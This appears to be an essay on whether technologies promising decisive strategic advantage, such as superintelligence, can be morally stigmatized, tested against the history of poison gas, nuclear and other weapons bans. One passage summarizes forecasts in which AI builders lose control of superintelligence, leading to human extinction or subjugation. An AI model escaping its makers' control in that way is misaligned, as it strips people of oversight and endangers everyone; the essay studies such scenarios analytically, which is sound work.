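# Why technologies that promise decisive strategic advantage resist stigma

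## What does it mean to stigmatize a technology?

A technology carries a moral stigma when people regard anyone who owns or uses it as disreputable, even if it works. Poison gas is the best-known case. Armies have known how to use it for more than a century, but a government that uses it today can expect condemnation from nearly every other. Campaigners have tried to attach the same stigma to nuclear weapons, and some now want to attach it to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks.

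Scholars of international relations disagree about when efforts to stigmatize a technology can succeed. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and the need for security, argue that moral stigma sticks only to technologies of little military or economic value. On this account, governments could condemn poison gas because they did not need it. If so, superintelligence would be the hardest technology to stigmatize, since many people expect it to bring military dominance and vast wealth. The question is whether the historical record supports the realists and, if it does, whether a pattern found in chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the slave trade also holds for a technology that nobody has yet built.

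### Stigma, taboo, ban and restraint

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma in 1963 as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting." Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, apply his idea to nuclear arms and stress that society decides which attributes are discrediting. They draw on the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who describe stigmatization as a process in which people label a difference, tie the label to a negative stereotype, divide "us" from "them," and then deny "them" status and material benefits. Link and Phelan hold that this process works only if the people doing the labelling have power. Goffman's account also requires the target to share the beliefs of the people who condemn it. Both conditions can be hard to meet with weapons, because the states with the most formidable arsenals are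 usually the strongest and often take pride in what they own. Governments can also fight back. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, treats condemned states as active agents with their own ways of coping.

A technology is stigmatized when people share the judgement that having or using it marks an actor as illegitimate, whatever the benefit. For example, a general has accepted a stigma against gas if he thinks no decent army would use it, even to win, but not if he has merely calculated that it isn't worth the trouble.

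A taboo is a stigma so strong that people mostly reject the forbidden act without weighing costs and benefits. Nina Tannenwald, who wrote the standard work on the nuclear case, defines a norm in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a standard of right or wrong, and a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition associated with danger. She adds that a taboo sets a clear limit, and that crossing it even once puts everyone in a new and unpredictable world. Over time, people stop thinking about the taboo and take it for granted.

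A legal ban is a rule in a treaty or statute. Restraint is not using or not building something, for any reason. Stigma, bans and restraint often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of weapons without stigmatizing them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a review of past attempts to limit weapons, lists these missiles among the arms that states have restricted because they could make a crisis unstable. Neither government thought it disgraceful to own a missile with that range, and the treaty still allowed similar missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

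Nuclear weapons became stigmatized without a treaty banning their use. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed it, and the nuclear powers had consistently voted against United Nations resolutions that called it illegal. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but would not rule it out for a state whose survival was at stake. American leaders in the 1950s had expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary battlefield equipment, yet by 2005, in Tannenwald's judgement, using them that way had become practically unthinkable. In 2017, 122 states voted for a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has done so.

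Fear alone can also produce restraint. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from ordering the bombing of British cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the expectation that Britain would reply in kind, rather than to legal concerns. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended.

A state may leave a weapon unused out of fear or out of shame, and its non-use alone doesn't show which. Tannenwald therefore insists that the taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself, and she looks for it in how officials talk, in institutions and in changes of military policy. Other scholars speak of a "tradition" of nuclear non-use, based on prudence about setting a bad precedent. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* points out that any violation ends a tradition by definition, while a taboo can survive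 one if everyone else treats the violator as an outcast.

### Use, possession and development

Norms differ in how much they forbid. Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which it applies. States can cut off access to the underlying technology, ban the development or stockpiling of a weapon, cap the number each state may hold, or restrict its use in war. For stigma, the important stages are use, possession and development. A norm against possession restricts a state more than a norm against use, and a norm against development goes further still because it applies before there is anything to possess.

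Chemical weapons show what difference the steps make. The states that signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 declared that the use of gas in war "has been justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" and promised one another not to use it. They did not promise to stop making or storing it, so for some seventy years a state could stockpile gas without breaking the protocol. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the signatories also framed their promise as a contract binding only among themselves. A party attacked with gas could lawfully respond in kind, and no party had any obligation to states outside the agreement. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis, also titled *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the result was in effect a ban on first use, with no provision for checking compliance.

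Diplomats knew about this gap before they signed. Zanders recounts that in 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. He thought this would be harder than with guns because many of the chemicals used to make gas also had commercial uses. The League's military advisers went further, saying that limits on peacetime production would not restrain anyone in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

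The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Under Article I, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use them, and to destroy any it has. Each party is bound independently, so another state's violation does not release it. Parties may not even use tear gas as a method of warfare, though their police may use it for riot control. NTI counts 193 ratifications. Outsiders can also measure the results of a ban on possession. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reports that eight states declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, the last of it at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023.

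The norm against nuclear weapons has covered their use but not possession in general. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to acquire them but lets five keep theirs pending disarmament, and Tannenwald notes that American leaders who came to think they should not use the bomb were still unwilling to give up deterrence. Supporters of the 2017 treaty want to extend the stigma to possession. Sauer and Reveraert therefore reject the common habit of speaking as if the weapons alone were the target. They argue that a stigma is meant to change what governments do, so it has to fall on the governments that hold the weapons. They also observe that officials from nuclear-armed states would rather it fell on the weapons.

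### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current AI industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

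The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the first builder might win. It means a lead in technology and power large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A better tank improves its owner's chances in the next war, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would leave no rival able to fight one. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, a reader proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as an example, since a few hundred men brought down two empires. Others objected that the conquests owed much to epidemics and local allies. The same reader suggested that the United States may have been close to such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had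 just survived losing far more than a few cities.

Experts have long disagreed about how AI could clear so high a bar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their predictions into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to take over AI research itself, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons and defences good enough to disarm its rivals cheaply, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of AI but expect its builders to lose control of it, probably leading to human extinction or permanent subjugation. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, a looser group, expect AI to take over many human tasks without enabling any one actor to prevail over the rest.

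The dominance and extinction doctrines both imply that a taboo on superintelligence would have to forbid building it, because a norm against use would come too late. If superintelligence brings dominance, its owner's rivals will no longer be able to punish misuse by the time it occurs. If its makers lose control of it, they will no longer decide how it is used. By contrast, the 1925 Geneva Protocol could sensibly ban using chemical weapons without banning their possession, because a gas shell harms no enemy until someone fires it.

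### Realism and constructivism

Realism is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by power and the need for security. Realists reason that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each must see to its own survival. They therefore expect moral rules to have little influence on security decisions. They expect the rules that do exist to mostly serve the strongest states, and governments to abandon a rule once keeping it puts them in danger. When a state leaves a weapon unused, a realist first looks for a prudent reason, such as fear of retaliation or doubt that the weapon would help. Tannenwald writes that traditional realists tend to see the nuclear taboo as largely indistinguishable from this kind of prudence.

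Constructivists hold that shared norms and identities shape what states want and do. They accept that governments pursue their interests, but ask where those interests come from. Sauer and Reveraert quote the political scientist Anne Harrington: "Nuclear weapons are powerful because we treat them as powerful." Constructivists therefore expect that protest movements and weaker states can sometimes constrain stronger states by changing what people expect of a respectable country. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo grew this way, despite years of resistance from the US government, though she grants that Cold War power politics also played a part. Constructivists also expect accident to matter. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons, out of countless inventions in weaponry, are stigmatized as illegitimate, and argues that historical contingency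 is a large part of the answer.

Realists and constructivists disagree most sharply about what makes a weapon valuable. Realists treat a weapon's usefulness as a hard fact that constrains any norm against it. Constructivists think usefulness depends partly on what people believe, so a successful stigma can make a weapon less valuable to its owner.

### The strong and the weak version of the realist claim

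A weapon's military value is how much more it adds to a state's chance of winning than the substitutes the state already has. A deadly weapon can therefore have almost no military value. In the First World War, some German soldiers carried a bayonet with a saw-toothed back for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found with one. Germany lost little by giving it up, since a plain bayonet was nearly as good for fighting.

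The strong version of the realist claim is that stigma sticks only to technologies of little military or economic value. Price describes this as the realist expectation that only useless weapons are effectively prohibited, and he thinks the taboo on chemical weapons does not fit it. The weak version is that stigma becomes harder to establish and keep as a technology's value rises. Price quotes an early statement close to this by M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that the rules of war restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness." Scharre and Lamberth are also closer to the weak version. They rank military value above every other influence on whether states want a ban, and they find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but they call it oversimplified to conclude that states can never ban a useful one.

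A single clear case of a valuable technology that people came to treat as illegitimate would refute the strong version. The weak version describes only a tendency, so refuting it would require showing that valuable technologies attract stigma about as easily as marginal ones. If the strong version is true, no campaign can make building superintelligence taboo while governments expect it to bring them dominance, so campaigners would have to change that expectation first. If only the weak version is true, a taboo is possible but would need unusually strong forces behind it.

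## Why might military value decide which stigmas stick?

Realists have asserted the link between a weapon's value and its stigma more often than they have explained it. Susan Martin, a political scientist whose own findings favour realism, writes in *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons* (2016) that realists have assumed, rather than demonstrated, that military utility governs decisions about weapons. Three mechanisms could explain the link. In selection, governments give up by treaty only the weapons they can spare. In defection, they break the rules in wartime when a weapon could decide the outcome. In reversal, a stigma fades once the weapon becomes useful again.

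### The realist starting point

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer states the premises most clearly in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He adds three assumptions to the basic realist ones about survival and the lack of any authority above states: every state can do others some harm, none can be certain of another's intentions, and each thinks strategically about how to survive. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power at their rivals' expense.

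Two worries then make cooperation hard. A state worries that an agreement will benefit its rival more than itself, which could make the rival a stronger enemy later. It also worries that the rival will cheat. Mearsheimer was writing about institutions such as NATO, not weapons taboos, but a taboo fits his definition of institutions as rules that mark some kinds of state behaviour as acceptable and others as unacceptable. He thinks such rules matter only at the margins. Military value makes both worries worse, since a rival's cheating is most dangerous when the weapon could win a war.

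### Selection: giving up what one can spare

Governments choose which bans to join, and realists expect them to choose those that require them to give up little military advantage. The weapons that end up stigmatized would then be those that no government much wanted, and the stigma would look strong only because no government had a strong reason to violate it.

Governments made such choices at the 1899 Hague peace conference, which Tsar Nicholas II initiated. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900) records that Russia proposed a five-year cap on the calibre of naval guns and the thickness of ships' armour. Every serious navy had guns and armour, and Washington and London promptly refused the cap by cable, as did nearly every other government. Nobody yet had a working gas shell, and a promise not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas passed with one vote against.

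The United States cast the vote against. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, a well-known theorist of sea power, objected that no such shell had been adequately tested, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or whether it would cause needless injury. He also thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when everyone accepted blowing the bottom out of a warship at midnight and leaving hundreds of sailors to drown. Mahan refused to give up gas while its military value was still unknown.

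A realist can argue that Mahan was prudent and that the other delegates gave up only a weapon they did not have. The episode is still awkward for realists, because their governments renounced a weapon that might have turned out to be decisive. Those governments did limit the risk, since the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound them only in wars between parties to it and stopped applying as soon as an outsider joined the fighting.

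Britain behaved more as realists would predict when the conference turned to bullets that expand or flatten in the body. Its army had found in the Chitral campaign of 1895, on India's north-west frontier, that the new hard-cased bullet could drill through a bone without breaking it, and that wounded men kept fighting. The British government therefore called greater stopping power "absolutely essential" and defended its own designs. The German delegate, by contrast, said his country had no intention of using such bullets.

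The strategist Colin Gray extended the selection argument from weapons to relationships between states. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described an arms control paradox in which the more strongly nations are motivated to fight one another, the less interested they are in limiting their arms. Sibylle Bauer, an arms control researcher, summarizes the view of such "hard realists" as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) gives the example of the United States, which does not need treaties with Britain or France and, he thinks, cannot get worthwhile ones from Russia or China.

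Mearsheimer disagrees in part. He cites the superpowers' Cold War treaties as evidence that rivals can strike deals if the terms roughly reflect the balance of power and ease fears of cheating. Trachtenberg replies that Moscow signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to hold back American technology, and then built up its offensive missiles. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and kept to a test ban that its own Senate had rejected, while its adversaries continued. Both advocate a stronger American arsenal, and their complaint conflicts with the selection argument. If Washington has repeatedly given up things it could have used, then at least one great power does not give up only what it can spare.

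### Defection: breaking the rules when it matters

It is easier to promise in peacetime to forgo a weapon than to keep that promise while losing a war. Mearsheimer uses the political scientist Charles Lipson's phrase "special peril of defection" for the danger that sets military agreements apart. Weapons can shift the balance of power so quickly that a state that cheats may defeat its victim before the victim can recover. A more decisive weapon increases both the gain from cheating and the loss to a state that keeps its word.

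Realists conclude that when armies keep the rules, they do so because they fear reprisal. Scharre and Lamberth agree, at least about the heat of battle, where they think international opprobrium restrains nobody. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who could not retaliate. If shame had restrained these governments, it should have protected defenceless people at least as well as well-armed ones. But Scharre and Lamberth also write that mutual restraint can rest on "internal norms of appropriateness" as well as on fear, so on their account reprisal may not explain every case.

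Martin tested the idea against American decisions in the Vietnam War. She asked whether officials reasoned about consequences, weighing benefits against drawbacks, or about appropriateness, meaning whether an act was right for a country like theirs. She looked at two kinds of chemical that many governments thought the Geneva Protocol covered: herbicides, which killed crops and stripped the forest of cover, and irritants such as tear gas. Officials asked whether the chemicals worked on the target, would help in Vietnam, and served wider American strategy. They weighed these benefits against the "political costs" of foreign and domestic disapproval, which they believed they could manage with good publicity.

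In November 1961 President Kennedy approved a limited trial of defoliants in Vietnam. American aircraft later sprayed almost 77 million litres of herbicide over about 2.6 million hectares. When officials debated destroying crops in 1962, Edward Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, objected that Americans had a tradition of not using food as a weapon. But he opened his memo by conceding that if the chemicals would make the difference between winning and losing, the United States must use them. Kennedy also approved a trial of crop destruction.

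Martin concludes that officials treated norms mainly as a cost and that military utility decided the matter. She anticipates the objection that a war in which the weapons were used is an easy case for realism. She also admits that government memos tend to be written in terms of costs and benefits, whatever their writers believe. She answers that officials could argue in moral terms when they wished, and that a 1958 policy document had ruled out preventive war as "unacceptable."

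The stigma on chemical weapons still affected US officials, who thought such weapons different enough to need attention from senior leaders. They argued that herbicides and tear gas fell outside the Geneva Protocol, never that the United States was free to ignore it. The United States had signed but not ratified the Protocol, as Martin clarified in a correction. It also used no lethal gas, which Martin attributes to the gas's lack of utility in that war. Her case therefore cannot show what Washington would have done if nerve gas had promised victory.

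### Reversal: old scruples and new uses

Mahan also told the conference that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel and perfidious, and that every navy now used them "without scruple." If he was right, moral disgust at useful weapons is temporary. Scharre and Lamberth describe similar cases. Rulers tried to control the crossbow and early firearms, which threatened the social order. The Hague delegates of 1899 made rules for weapons dropped from balloons without foreseeing how hard it would be to defend against air attack. As aircraft improved, bombing became more valuable, and wartime governments abandoned the limits on it.

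Reversal is the least well supported of the three mechanisms. Firearms, torpedoes and bombers were all fairly new when people objected to them, and none of the objections had become a taboo that officials took for granted. These examples show that a new stigma may fade once a weapon proves successful. To show that an established stigma would fade too, realists would need an example of a weapon that most governments had long treated as illegitimate and then took up again once it became more useful.

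### Value depends on the alternatives

Murrow argued in his memo that the United States had to use defoliants if it would lose without them, but should think hard about the consequences if it might win either way. By this reasoning, a weapon's military value depends on how much it improves the chance of winning. A bullet that leaves glass in the body hardly improves it, and neither does a saw-backed bayonet. X-rays do not show glass, so the wound is harder to treat, but the bullet disables a soldier no better than an ordinary one.

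A weapon's value also differs from one state to another, as the dispute over expanding bullets showed, and it depends on what people believe. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that defoliation prevented ambushes, since bare trunks and branches still gave cover, and one suggested that clearer sight lines helped attackers as much as defenders. The trials did not settle the argument, and the spraying continued because commanders in the field kept asking for it. The doubters in effect had to prove that it was useless. A government at war tends to give a possible advantage the benefit of the doubt, so a weapon's supposed value can override moral objections even if no one has shown that the weapon works.

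Scharre and Lamberth describe a state's interest in arms control as a balance between wanting to keep a weapon and wanting to deny it to its enemies. Every government may therefore prefer that nobody had a weapon, even an extremely useful one. Even on Mearsheimer's premises, a ban that weakens two rivals equally leaves their relative power unchanged, so concern for relative power gives neither a reason to refuse it. High value blocks a ban chiefly when one side expects to gain more from the weapon than the other, or when neither can check whether the other is cheating.

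### From a theory to a list of criteria

Two legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof in 2014 and Sean Watts in 2015, went through the history of weapons law to find out which features of a weapon predict whether rules against it will hold. Crootof studied outright bans, while Watts studied regulation of any kind. Scharre and Lamberth built on both and reduced the question to two parts. Desirability sets a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and feasibility covers the practical conditions for an agreement. The three schemes overlap a good deal:

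| | Watts: six factors | Crootof: eight factors | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effective and widely deployed weapons resist regulation | Weapons of proven utility, or that offer the only means to some end, resist bans | Value is the most important influence on whether states want control |
| Harm | Weapons whose wounds military hospitals can already treat resist regulation | Unnecessary suffering and an inability to spare civilians make a ban likelier | Cruelty, danger to civilians, instability and social disruption all count in favour of control |
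| Politics | Notoriety helps; new weapons have a mixed record; powerful states try to restrain disruptive weapons but rarely succeed | Campaigns and public opinion help, but are "far from decisive"; success depends on how many states join, and which | The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances |
| Form of the rule | | Narrow, clear bans work better; an earlier treaty helps unless new technology makes the weapon more useful | States need a clear line, the ability to comply and a way to verify; earlier successes help |

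Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts finds the strongest resistance where a weapon gives unprecedented access to enemy targets and can ensure dominance, which nearly describes decisive strategic advantage. Scharre and Lamberth make the same point by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, yet governments have banned the possession of chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons offer a unique advantage.

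Scharre and Lamberth also cite gas as a reason not to rule out bans on useful weapons. The threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks, which hamper breathing, sight and aim. The two argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted. In their view, most governments think its advantages are too small to justify the added suffering and the risk of reprisal.

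Feasibility could also explain some failures that realists might attribute to military value. Limits on submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime. Both weapons were useful, but the rules allowed some uses and forbade others, and commanders found them hard to follow in practice. Complete bans have generally lasted longer. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked better than the partial limits states tried, though no government tested this.

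### What would refute each version

If people infer that a weapon was useless because states banned it, no evidence can count against the strong version. They have to judge its value from evidence that predates the ban, such as what officers said about it, how much governments spent on it and what alternatives they had.

To refute the strong version, a technology must meet three conditions. Governments or their armed forces must have believed that it gave them something its substitutes could not. People must have come to see having or using it as illegitimate, and the evidence for this must go beyond non-use, which fear could also explain. Finally, the stigma must have taken hold while the technology was still valuable, since realists would expect stigma to follow the arrival of a better substitute. The strongest evidence would be a state that was losing a war, had the weapon, feared no reprisal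 and still held back on principle.

Attacks on water supplies may have become stigmatized despite their military value. According to The World (2021), the political scientist Charlotte Grech-Madin argues that the taboo on using water as a weapon arose from a moral response prompted by human rights advocates, not because the tactic became less useful. In the Second World War both sides routinely attacked water sources, and a British raid on German dams killed 1,600 civilians. Later combatants tried to disguise such attacks. The case would refute the strong version of the claim that military value decides which stigmas stick if armies could not have achieved the same results with ordinary bombing. If they could have, attacking water added little military value.

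Testing the weak version requires comparing many technologies, including those that campaigners failed to stigmatize. The comparison has to control for how horrible each technology was and how hard people campaigned against it, and measure how long each stigma lasted as well as whether one formed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* leans against the weak version, arguing that debates about whether a weapon is appropriate are often independent of its military utility. Its best example is that many of the most powerful weapons in the American arsenal are among the least politically usable, but a realist would reply that nuclear weapons go unused because they invite retaliation.

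Scharre and Lamberth come closest to making the comparison. They review cases from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties and find that most successful bans cover weapons of limited effectiveness. This supports the weak version only indirectly, because they count a case as a success when states hold back for any reason, so their tally measures restraint rather than stigma. They also already knew whether each ban had held when they judged the weapon's value.

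## Were chemical weapons and blinding lasers banned because they were of little use?

Realists' favorite examples are poison gas and blinding lasers, which governments have outlawed and most armies do without. The historian Bret Devereaux argues that armies gave up gas because it does not work well enough to be worth having. Richard Price, whose study of the chemical weapons taboo stresses accident and politics, thinks usefulness cannot explain the ban. The dispute over lasers is narrower, because hardly anyone claims they would have changed the course of a war.

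### From The Hague to the trenches

According to *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013), the Hague declaration of 1899 against gas shells passed because the delegates wanted some agreements to show for a grandiose conference, and they gave up little by promising not to use a weapon nobody yet had.

Opponents of chemical weapons could draw on older scruples, because a faint stigma existed before the weapons did. Price recounts in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that the Hague conferences banned poison without any real discussion. During the Crimean War, the British had rejected a proposal to use choking smoke because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. After the United States voted against the ban on gas shells, one of its commissioners noticed a tendency to attach "odium" to the American position.

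The 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches, a method the declaration did not cover. The Germans pointed to this loophole, but they also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers. Their enemies soon used it too. By the usual estimate, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties, including some 90,000 deaths, in a war that killed roughly nine million soldiers.

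Masks help explain why so few of the gas casualties died. Chlorine did much less harm to troops who wore them, so armies turned to mustard gas, which also blisters the skin. But mustard gas lingers, and an attacker who broke the enemy line with it then had to cross contaminated ground. Tanks and new infantry tactics eventually broke the stalemate in the trenches, which gas had never done.

Moral objections to gas also weakened as it became familiar. Price writes that as soldiers learned to protect themselves, many grudgingly came to accept gas as one more unavoidable technology. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, himself a gas casualty, recommended it for future wars as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, the veterans' organization, called it one of the most humane weapons of the war and the most effective at ending a war.

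People who wanted to keep gas weapons did much to revive the stigma against them between the wars. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Price and Nina Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas warfare departments, especially in the United States and Britain, exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. The industry wanted tariffs, and the departments wanted to avoid being shut down. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening predictions, and the alarm put a ban back on the diplomatic agenda.

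At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised the delegates to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid only its use against cities and civilians. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed banning it altogether, and the conference agreed. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

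Politicians banned a weapon that their own experts wanted to keep, which is a problem for the strong version of the realist claim. But the delegates did not think they were giving up much. They believed they were only repeating earlier prohibitions, in which they had little confidence after the war, and they remained free to prepare for gas warfare. Hughes would have settled for the experts' version if he had met stiff resistance. States can more easily accept a ban on a valuable weapon when it lets them keep their stockpiles.

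### Why gas does not suit mobile armies

Devereaux's essay *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* makes the best modern case for the realist view. He argues that armies abandoned gas, like war zeppelins, because it did not work within modern tactics. He judges gas by how much more useful it is than what armies would use instead, which is mostly high explosive.

Devereaux starts from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of the "modern system," a way of fighting that emerged from the First World War. Artillery and machine guns can destroy anything that stays visible and still. Armies that have mastered the system therefore use cover and concealment when they defend, and when they attack they go around strong points and try to move faster than the enemy can react. This takes expensive equipment, long training, and junior officers whom the government trusts to make their own decisions.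 Devereaux calls armies that cannot do it "static-system" armies, since they tend to fall back on trenches and sieges.

Gas is poorly suited to a war of movement. A persistent agent such as mustard gas blocks the attacker's own path. A nerve agent such as sarin disperses quickly, but it is expensive, hard to store and needed in enormous quantities. A Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the packed Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. An army could not count on finding its enemy in such favourable conditions.

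Devereaux, following the biologist Matthew Meselson, also argues that protection is far cheaper against gas than against explosives. He puts the price of a modern American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at a little less, compared with some $700 for a rifle. A rich army can therefore make its enemy's gas nearly useless for a few hundred dollars a soldier, whereas no wearable armour will stop a one-ton bomb.

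Devereaux then compares gas with other weapons that campaigners have tried to ban. The United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, yet all four agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. He reasons that if moral disgust had led these governments to give up gas, it should have led them to give up landmines too. He concludes that a weapon can be banned only once the great powers have no more use for it, after which they may enforce the ban on smaller states. He predicts that chemical warfare will return if someone invents an agent that defeats masks and suits.

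The comparison is strong evidence that low value made it easier for the great powers to give up gas. It is weaker evidence for his claim that morality "was never at issue," because landmines and gas differ in more than usefulness. Governments had condemned gas by treaty for seventy years before they agreed to destroy it, while landmines had been standard equipment. He also grants that using gas loses a government diplomatic support and may demoralize its own soldiers. Both effects depend on people finding gas repellent.

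Devereaux's argument also implies that gas remains valuable to poor armies fighting other poor armies, which cannot afford masks or the training to use them. We would therefore expect poor states to resist the ban most. Some Middle Eastern governments did hold out, but Price reports that by late 2013 only six states remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Devereaux could reply that the great powers pressured the rest. That explains why weak states comply, but it makes the ban depend on the interests of strong states rather than on gas being useless to every state that gave it up.

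### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Most governments expected gas in the Second World War, and both sides had it. Italy had used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. But no power used it on the battlefields of Europe. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, stresses that Western strategists always kept gas in mind and would have used it if the enemy had done so first.

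Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation, the obvious explanation, was enough to keep states from using gas in the Second World War. They were fighting for survival and had already bombed cities and massacred civilians. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with the German army outside Moscow, would have held back a weapon he thought could win. He concludes that the generals never found a situation in which gas offered an advantage.

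According to Price and Tannenwald, historians usually give three reasons why gas was not used: mutual threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence that public opinion and the Geneva Protocol reinforced, and the armed forces' lack of readiness. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of terrible retaliation restrained the use of gas when it did not stop governments from attacking merchant ships with submarines or cities with incendiary bombs. They argue that decades of condemnation had already marked gas as a threshold that a government would think hard about crossing.

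In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits that governments had placed on submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and gas. All three had military importance, and all three produced accidents that might have led to escalation. The limits on submarines collapsed soon after the fighting began, and those on bombing followed. Only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro thinks the culture of each military organization, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, explains the difference better than the balance of power or international norms. An army that did not see gas as part of its way of war had little interest in starting to use it, and its leaders tended to let provocations pass.

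Practical limits may help explain why Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in World War II. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas, but many of the newest agents were not available in a form the army could deliver when war came. Conventional attacks then succeeded quickly and raw materials ran short, so Germany gave gas less priority. It also feared Allied retaliation.

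Legro's German evidence supports Devereaux, since an army that was winning by movement had little need of gas, but Legro's theory fits Devereaux's argument less well. If an organization's habits decide which weapons count as useful, officers partly judge a weapon's usefulness before they test it, and another army with the same chemicals might have judged differently. A realist therefore cannot treat generals' low opinion of gas as a simple measure of its value.

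### Where gas would have paid

Price and Tannenwald list several wars in which governments did not use chemical weapons although they faced no threat of retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French campaigns in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Devereaux thinks Soviet forces may have used gas against civilians in Afghanistan, but Price notes that nobody has substantiated the allegations. These cases count against fear of retaliation as the explanation, but they do not show that the armies thought gas would help, so they do not refute Devereaux's argument.

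The Pacific campaign of 1944–45 is a harder case for Devereaux. Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels on island after island, and American troops took heavy losses clearing them. Gas sinks and spreads through enclosed spaces, which explosives reach poorly. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the US Army called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses." Price and Tannenwald maintain that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind and that gas would have been enormously effective. In Devereaux's account of mobile warfare, a concealed, dug-in enemy makes gas pointless, but in the Pacific gas was well suited to attacking such an enemy.

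The United States did not use gas against Japan. President Roosevelt staunchly opposed chemical warfare, and Price treats his opposition as one of the main restraints. But the restraints were weakening by 1945. Roosevelt died in April, and his successor, Harry Truman, did not seem as opposed to gas. Wartime propaganda that portrayed the Japanese as less than human had made gas more acceptable to much of the American public. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese.

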